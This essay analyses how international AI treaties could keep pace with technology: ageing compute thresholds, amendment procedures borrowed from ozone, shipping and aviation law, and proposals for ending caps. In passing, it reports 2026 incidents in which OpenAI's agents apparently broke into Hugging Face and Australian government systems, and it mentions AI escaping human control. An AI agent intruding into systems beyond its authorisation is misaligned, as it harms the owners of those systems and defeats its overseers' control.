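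The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to this. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the idea, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The parties promised to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", as quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

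The record suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of consent from states that build autonomous weapons, which faster drafting would not have solved. The experts had already agreed on much of the content before the conference opened. Better AI has also not made the definition of an autonomous weapon obsolete, because the definition describes what the weapon does, not which chip or model controls it.

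The delay still matters, for the reason Collingridge gave. Activists say armies have already used, in a few cases, drones that choose their own targets. As more armies buy and train with them, more governments will have something to lose from a ban.

Supporters could go around the consensus rule, as other negotiators have done. In 1996 India blocked the test ban treaty in the Geneva disarmament conference. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But India is one of the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can take effect, and it has not signed. Canada and Norway led separate talks on a ban on anti-personnel mines, which took about a year by Bennett's count. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, yet the ban largely ended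 the trade in mines. The same route would achieve less for frontier AI if the United States and China stayed out.

### How a compute threshold ages

The premise that treaty terms depend on changing technical details is easiest to test on a number. Suppose a treaty applies to training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP because a model currently needs that much compute to reach some dangerous ability. As developers find better methods and data, they need less. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

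10²⁵ / rᵗ

This reaches a tenth of the threshold when rᵗ = 10, or after 1 / log₁₀(r) years. That takes about 2.1 years (1 / 0.477) with a 3-fold yearly fall and about 1.3 years (1 / 0.778) with a 6-fold fall.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after 2 years | FLOP needed after 4 years | Years until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2.1 |
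| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 1.3 |

If negotiators set the compute threshold at their first meeting and the treaty entered into force four years later, a developer could by then reach the dangerous ability with about 1% of the threshold, assuming the compute required fell to a third each year. The pause that Gan models has a similar time limit, because deterrence weakens as compute grows.

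The rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The compute needed would therefore fall about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, and a tenth of the original compute would be enough after 1.4 to 3.9 years. The 6-fold rate is slightly above the 5.3-fold upper bound, so it is better read as a pessimistic assumption than as a measurement.

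Ho and colleagues measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. Their estimate leaves out much of the recent progress from reinforcement learning and from letting models work longer on a problem. The training compute required could also fall faster for some abilities than for others. For example, a model might soon need far less of it to help with a cyberattack, while some other ability might still require a very large model.

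States must raise a compute threshold as training runs grow if they want it to cover only the most advanced models, but lower it as methods improve if they want it to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. Parties that agreed on 10²⁵ operations without agreeing on the threshold's purpose could later disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

### The nuclear accident convention of 1986

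States can write a treaty much faster when they want to. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only after Swedish monitors had detected radiation two days later. On 26 September, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), three states agreed to be bound the same day, which was enough to bring the treaty into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

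The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the convention, including the World Health Organization, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. If an accident may send radioactive material across a border and endanger people in another country, a party must notify affected states and the IAEA and give the accident's time, place and nature.

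Governments quickly agreed on the nuclear accident notification convention partly because it did not restrict reactors, and partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985. They took until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers nuclear power plants themselves.

Only some of the conditions that helped in 1986 hold after the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face and Australian government files.

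| Condition | After Chernobyl | After the AI incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm across borders | Fallout over much of Europe | Intrusions into foreign systems, with far less harm |
| A measurable trigger | Radioactive material | No agreed definition of an incident |
| Earlier rules to build on | IAEA guidelines | Reporting duties in EU and Californian law |
| An organisation to receive reports | The IAEA, with both superpowers as members | None with that task and both the US and China as members |
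| Consent of the country responsible | The Soviet Union signed | The US accepts a channel with China but rejects global governance |
| Low cost | A duty to notify | The same, if the treaty asks for nothing more |

The closest similarity to AI is the small burden on governments. They could accept a duty to report AI incidents without slowing their developers or revealing how a model works, though a report might still embarrass them.

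Detection is a bigger obstacle. A Swedish monitor can recognise fallout regardless of what Moscow says, but an attack by an AI agent may look like any other attack. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, but OpenAI did not find until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A government that has to notify other states therefore depends on what companies tell it, and no US federal law yet requires developers to report such incidents.

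By 4 December 2026, less than five months had passed since the July attack, so AI diplomacy was not yet slower than nuclear diplomacy had been in 1986. But the US–China incident channel still had no public definition of an incident, and Singapore's convention was only a proposal. Bennett found that nearly all successful arms control treaties followed a disaster or an urgent threat, often after years of preparation. The incidents of 2026 may have been too mild to have the same effect. If so, governments could still agree on a definition and a draft in the meantime, so they would not have to start after a worse incident.

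### Terms that age and terms that last

How far the slowness of treaties matters depends on the kind of term.

| Term | What would make it obsolete | Likely useful life if nobody revises it |
|---|---|---|
| A pass mark on a named benchmark | Models score close to 100% | About a year, judging by FrontierMath |
| A fixed compute threshold | Better methods or larger training runs | One to four years |
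| A limit on the speed of a chip | New chips, or chips designed to fit the limit | About a year, judging by the US rules of 2022 |
| A duty to report incidents | New kinds of incident | Long, if the definition describes the harm |
| A duty to test models before release | Developers use their best models only in-house | Long, if testers may update their methods |
| A human decision before a military strike | Weapons too fast for a person to supervise | Long, though the pressure to break it may grow |

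The pacing argument is convincing against fixed numbers and named tests that states cannot easily revise. It is much weaker against duties to report, to test or to keep a person in charge, because these remain possible as models improve. The 1986 convention still makes sense for reactors designed after states signed it. Bennett likewise finds that states seem to agree more readily on limits to behaviour than on limits to quantities, and that they can check limits to behaviour more easily, though only after someone has broken them.

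Lasting terms leave more open to interpretation. A duty to test with "current methods" can still apply after many generations of models, but South Korea's and Singapore's institutes both used current methods and got very different scores. A state could meet the wording of such a duty with a weak test, and without a court or agency to interpret it, other states could only complain.

Marchant would put the details that go out of date fastest into soft law, such as guidelines and private standards, which can be changed without a legislature. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he points out that some people had insisted on binding law for nanotechnology 15 years earlier, yet the United States still had none specific to it. But he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no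 public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were kept. Soft law therefore suits shared test methods better than compute caps, which give states a reason to cheat.

General wording cannot keep a compute cap from becoming outdated, because a cap without a number forbids nothing. The parties would therefore need a way to lower the number as evidence came in, without negotiating a new treaty each time.

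## Agreements that can be revised after signature

How easily states can change a treaty depends mostly on who has to agree to the change. Under the ordinary rule, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Each government has to go back to its own legislature, and some never do. But states have used faster procedures since the 1940s, most of which take away some states' power to block or delay a change.

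### Framework treaties and protocols

A *framework treaty* sets out general duties and leaves specific limits to *protocols*, which are separate treaties that the parties negotiate later. The title of Singapore's proposed UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards suggests this approach. Each state keeps its veto because it decides for itself whether to ratify a protocol.

Governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, when they were not yet sure enough of the science to promise cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol, which contained the cuts, took effect less than four years later. Climate talks went more slowly. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. A framework lets states start before they agree on numbers,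 but each protocol is subject to the same delays as an ordinary treaty.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure for numbers. An *adjustment* changes the size or timing of cuts in chemicals that the Protocol already controls, and it binds every party without a new ratification. NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) gives the current rules:

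1. The parties assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology, with the help of expert panels.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
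4. The adjustment takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice, unless they choose another date.

States also negotiated the voting rule. The 1987 text required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so a few large consumers could block a change (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Article 2*). The London Amendment replaced that test with the two separate majorities, which let developing countries as a group block a change (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *The London Amendment (1990)*).

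The Montreal Protocol's original text would have let developed countries keep using CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, at half their 1986 level after mid-1998. Two rounds of adjustments cut that limit to zero from January 1996, except for essential uses. Megumi Seki of the Ozone Secretariat calls the approach "start and strengthen" in Mongabay's *Ever-evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021). The Protocol initially covered eight chemicals, and by 2021 it covered about 100 that deplete ozone, plus 18 that warm the climate.

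Adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, which each state must ratify. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* shows how much slower this can be than an adjustment. The parties agreed an adjustment in Quito in November 2018, and it took effect about seven months later, in June 2019. The Kigali Amendment, which added the climate-warming chemicals, entered into force more than two years after its adoption. The parties had already spent six years in talks just to agree on a path towards it. The US Senate did not approve it until September 2022, by 69 votes to 27. The first four amendments reached universal ratification only in 2014, 24 years after the parties adopted the earliest of them.

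An AI treaty could make the same distinction. Changing a training threshold would be an adjustment, while extending the treaty to the compute that models use after training would be an amendment.

### Tacit acceptance at sea and in the air

Under *tacit acceptance*, a change binds every party that does not object by a set date. The best-known example is SOLAS, the 1974 convention on the safety of life at sea, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO) administers. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (acts.co.za, 1951) reproduces the convention's amendment rules. A proposal must circulate for six months before the IMO's safety committee considers it. Two-thirds of the governments present and voting can adopt it, if at least a third of all parties are present.

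For most of the technical annex, a change counts as accepted after two years unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. The committee can shorten this period to no less than one year. An accepted change takes effect six months later for every party that did not object. Changes to the convention's main articles still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

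IMO's *Conventions* reports that technical changes now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Under the previous version of SOLAS, from 1960, changes needed explicit acceptance by governments, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 were accepted by enough of them. Amendments to the IMO's founding convention still need explicit acceptance. One of November 1991 took effect in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention* (1991), and one of November 1993 took nine years, according to United Nations Treaty Collection's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* (1993). These amendments concerned the organisation's own structure, which may have seemed less urgent than ship safety, but it is hard to explain a difference between two years and 17 by subject alone.

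If a state objects to an amendment under SOLAS, other parties need not recognise its ship certificates on the matter the amendment covers, so its ships may have trouble in foreign ports. Governments could copy this rule for AI tests. A state that rejected a new test method would keep its old one, but the other states would no longer have to accept its results.

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation, is generally regarded as the first multilateral treaty with tacit acceptance (Marciniak, 2022, *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)*). The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt a technical standard in an annex by a two-thirds vote. The standard normally takes effect three months after it is sent to member states, unless a majority of them disapprove. A state that cannot or will not comply must report how its own rules differ. Preparing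 a standard usually takes about two years, so most of the delay comes from technical work rather than waiting for consent.

### Lists that need consensus

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which include the United States and Russia but not China, agree on lists of weapons and civilian technologies with military uses, and then control exports of them under national law. They normally update the lists once a year by consensus, so any member can veto a change. For years this worked tolerably well. As ordinary computers became faster, the members repeatedly raised the speed at which a computer needed an export licence.

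After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Wassenaar Arrangement's members could agree on few substantial additions, and Western governments blamed Russian obstruction. Several states then adopted matching controls outside the Arrangement. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment, with easier terms for exports to countries that had equivalent rules. A year later the EU expanded its own list to include items that Wassenaar members had been unable to adopt. Acting outside the agreement to get around one member's veto would be much less useful for a compute cap, which needs both the United States and China.

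### The European Commission's power to amend

EU members have gone furthest in giving up individual vetoes. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold by a *delegated act*, a legal measure it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Blocking the change takes a majority of Parliament's members or a qualified majority in the Council, so no single government can veto it.

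The Commission could therefore have changed the threshold within months. Experts and several governments had asked for a revision, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ on 4 December 2026. A fast procedure saves little time if the body in charge has not decided on a new threshold.

| Device | How a change takes effect | Time after adoption | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol to a framework treaty | Enough states ratify | Often years | Each state, for itself |
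| Montreal adjustment | Parties vote; all are bound | About six to eight months | More than a third of voters, or half of either group |
| SOLAS annex | Too few parties object | 18 to 24 months | More than a third of parties, or half of world tonnage |
| Aviation annex | Most states stay silent | Normally three months or more | A majority of states; one state can report a difference |
| Wassenaar list | Every member agrees, then changes national law | Varies by country | Any member |
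| EU delegated act | Parliament and Council do not object | Three to six months | Parliament or Council |

### An annex for AI

Suppose 60 states, including the United States and China, sign a treaty on testing frontier models. The main text requires developers to test any model above a compute threshold, governments to report serious incidents, and each party to accept tests by other parties' institutes. One annex lists the approved test methods. A second sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and gives the rules for counting compute. Amendments to the main text require ratification, but amendments to the annexes can take effect by tacit acceptance. An expert body reviews both annexes every January and July and may propose changes.

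In January 2028 the experts propose raising the threshold to 10²⁶, because the old one now covers many models that are far from the frontier. The table shows how the proposal would proceed under the shortest periods that SOLAS allows, and under a consensus rule with the same six months' notice and six months to prepare.

| Date | Tacit acceptance | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | Experts circulate the proposal | Experts circulate the proposal |
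| July 2028 | Two-thirds of those voting adopt it | All 60 agree, or it fails |
| January 2029 | States may still object | It takes effect |
| July 2029 | The period for objections ends | – |
| January 2030 | It takes effect | – |

Consensus is a year faster than tacit acceptance if no state objects. But if each of 60 states independently has a 2% chance of objecting, the chance that all of them agree is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Under tacit acceptance, 21 states would have to object to block a revision, which would almost never happen at that rate. Real objections tend to come in blocs, so the difference between the two procedures would be smaller in practice.

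The SOLAS periods are also too long for AI. The experts would have completed three more reviews by January 2030. If the change lowered the number, and the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell to a third of its previous level each year, the compute needed when the change took effect would be one ninth of what it was when the change was proposed. The new number could apply by July 2028 if the periods were shortened to two months' notice, three months for objections and one month to prepare, but governments would then have much less time to consult their legislatures and developers.

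A second way to block a change matters more for the great powers. The obvious AI counterpart to shipping tonnage is compute, most of which is in the United States. A rule that let states with half the world's compute block a change would therefore give the United States a veto but not China, which would have little reason to sign. Requiring separate majorities, as the Montreal Protocol does, would not help if the group of leading AI states had only two members, because either could block a change. If the group had five members, three could carry a change and neither power could block it alone. But the United States and China may insist on vetoes as a condition of joining.

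Scher and colleagues accept those vetoes in their draft treaty on superintelligence. The head of its technical body could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The two countries could also amend the treaty's main articles without a vote by the other parties. Revision would be fast when they agreed, but otherwise no faster than under Wassenaar.

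#### Why the direction of a change matters

If a state objects to raising the testing threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, its developers keep testing models above 10²⁵, and no one else is less safe. But if a state objects to lowering the threshold, its developers could keep training models between the new threshold and the old one without testing them. A single state that objects to lowering a compute cap could gain a lead over every state that accepted the lower limit.

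Tacit acceptance with a right to object therefore suits test methods and looser thresholds. Tighter caps would need something closer to an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, which binds even the states that voted against it unless they withdraw. The countries with the most compute would find that hardest to accept.

### What the existing expert panels can add

Two international panels already review the evidence on AI. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* came out in full in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The UN's Scientific Panel reports once a year and can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

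Both can tell governments that a benchmark has become too easy, or that smaller models can now do what only large ones could before. Their members come from many countries, so their findings are harder to dismiss as one government's view. The updates to Bengio's report show that a panel can report more than once a year, as a six-monthly review would require.

Neither panel can do the expert body's whole job. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, and the General Assembly asked the UN Panel for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The UN Panel's mandate also excludes military AI. Both panels work mainly from existing research, so they may not learn what an unreleased model can do unless its developer chooses to publish that information. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body could require tests of models trained under its supervision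 and use the results to decide whether the thresholds still made sense.

The ozone panels had influence partly because the Protocol required parties to base adjustments on the panels' assessments, and the parties could make binding decisions at their meetings. No AI treaty gives either AI panel that role. The United States voted against appointing the UN Panel, so a treaty that formally relied on it might lose U.S. support. A separate technical committee could use both panels' findings and still have its own access to models and data.

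### Objections to easier revision

A state that agrees to tacit acceptance consents to future changes without knowing what they will be. States can limit this risk in the main text, for example by forbidding any change of more than tenfold in a year. A state may also stay silent only because an overworked ministry missed the notice. Under SOLAS, a government can still exempt itself from a change for up to a year if it gives notice before the change takes effect. These safeguards return some control to governments, though a legislature still has less say than it would over a new treaty.

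National constitutions can also obstruct later revisions. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), which concerned a decision by the Montreal parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, a US appeals court ruled that such later decisions were political commitments and not law that American courts could enforce. It also saw constitutional problems in letting an international body make US law. Congress can avoid much of this difficulty by authorising an agency in advance to adopt changes. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out of a chemical if the Protocol's schedule becomes stricter. An American law on frontier AI with a fixed figure of 10²⁶ operations would need a similar clause, or Congress would have to vote again after each agreed change.

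The risk that developers will capture the expert body is harder to address. A few companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier training, and a tenfold rise in the threshold could exempt some of them from testing. Industry experts also sat on the ozone technology panels, where they helped identify substitutes for the banned chemicals. But many chemical companies could sell those substitutes, while an AI developer has no equivalent product to sell in place of a larger model. An AI treaty could let company staff give evidence but not vote, and require the experts to publish their reasons. Governments would also make the final decision, although those that hope to protect their own companies might welcome a proposal that favors developers.

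Some states may refuse to join a treaty that others can later change without their consent. The Montreal Protocol on ozone suggests that this objection can be overcome. It reached universal ratification in 2008, even though its adjustments bind members that vote against them. But the protocol also restricted trade with non-members and paid developing countries to comply. An AI treaty with a similar rule would probably need comparable incentives, such as access to chips or recognition of members' test results.

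### Expiry and exit

States can also limit how long they are bound. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) that governments use time limits and planned renegotiation when they are unsure how an agreement's benefits will be shared. A government that gets a poor share can then ask for new terms at a known date. Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. In 1995, after seeing how it worked, the parties extended it indefinitely.

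An expiry date gives every state whose participation is essential a veto over renewal. This makes signing less risky, but a useful limit can lapse because the parties have fallen out over something else. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired.

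#### Finke's account of when limits should end

Most proposals for limiting AI include little about how the limits would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes up that question for a compute cap that China and the NATO states have signed. Meeting a *relaxation condition* lets the parties raise the cap, while meeting a *termination condition* ends the agreement. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none that specified a particular achievement after which it would end.

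He judges possible conditions by four standards, listed here from most to least important. Accuracy means that the condition is met only when the danger has fallen. Sovereignty means that a state can still leave if its own assessment changes. Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. Precedent means that earlier treaties have used something similar with success.

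| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and in society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
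| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgements, and some are open to question. For example, it may be harder to verify that no incidents have occurred than he suggests, given how long OpenAI took to find that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. He does acknowledge that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

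Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for raising a cap, but nobody yet knows how to define sufficient progress. Finke therefore recommends a cap that lasts five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising it. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the cap for two years or let it expire.

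A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and he wants the parties to have time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. The period is short for a treaty, though about 28% of the treaties in a sample of 86 that he cites have shorter ones. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. Their version protects the remaining parties better, but a government that might want to leave would be less willing to sign it.

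Finke is right that negotiators need to settle how a cap would end, because a government is unlikely to give up valuable technology indefinitely on a promise to reconsider later. But under his default, a state that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension. He suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties decide, which would help only if that state was outside the subset. If the cap continued by default instead, a country that was ahead when it began could block any increase to stay ahead.

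The plan also provides only for loosening the cap. Better methods make a fixed cap less effective, so the parties would need a way to lower it during the five years as well as a rule for raising it afterwards.
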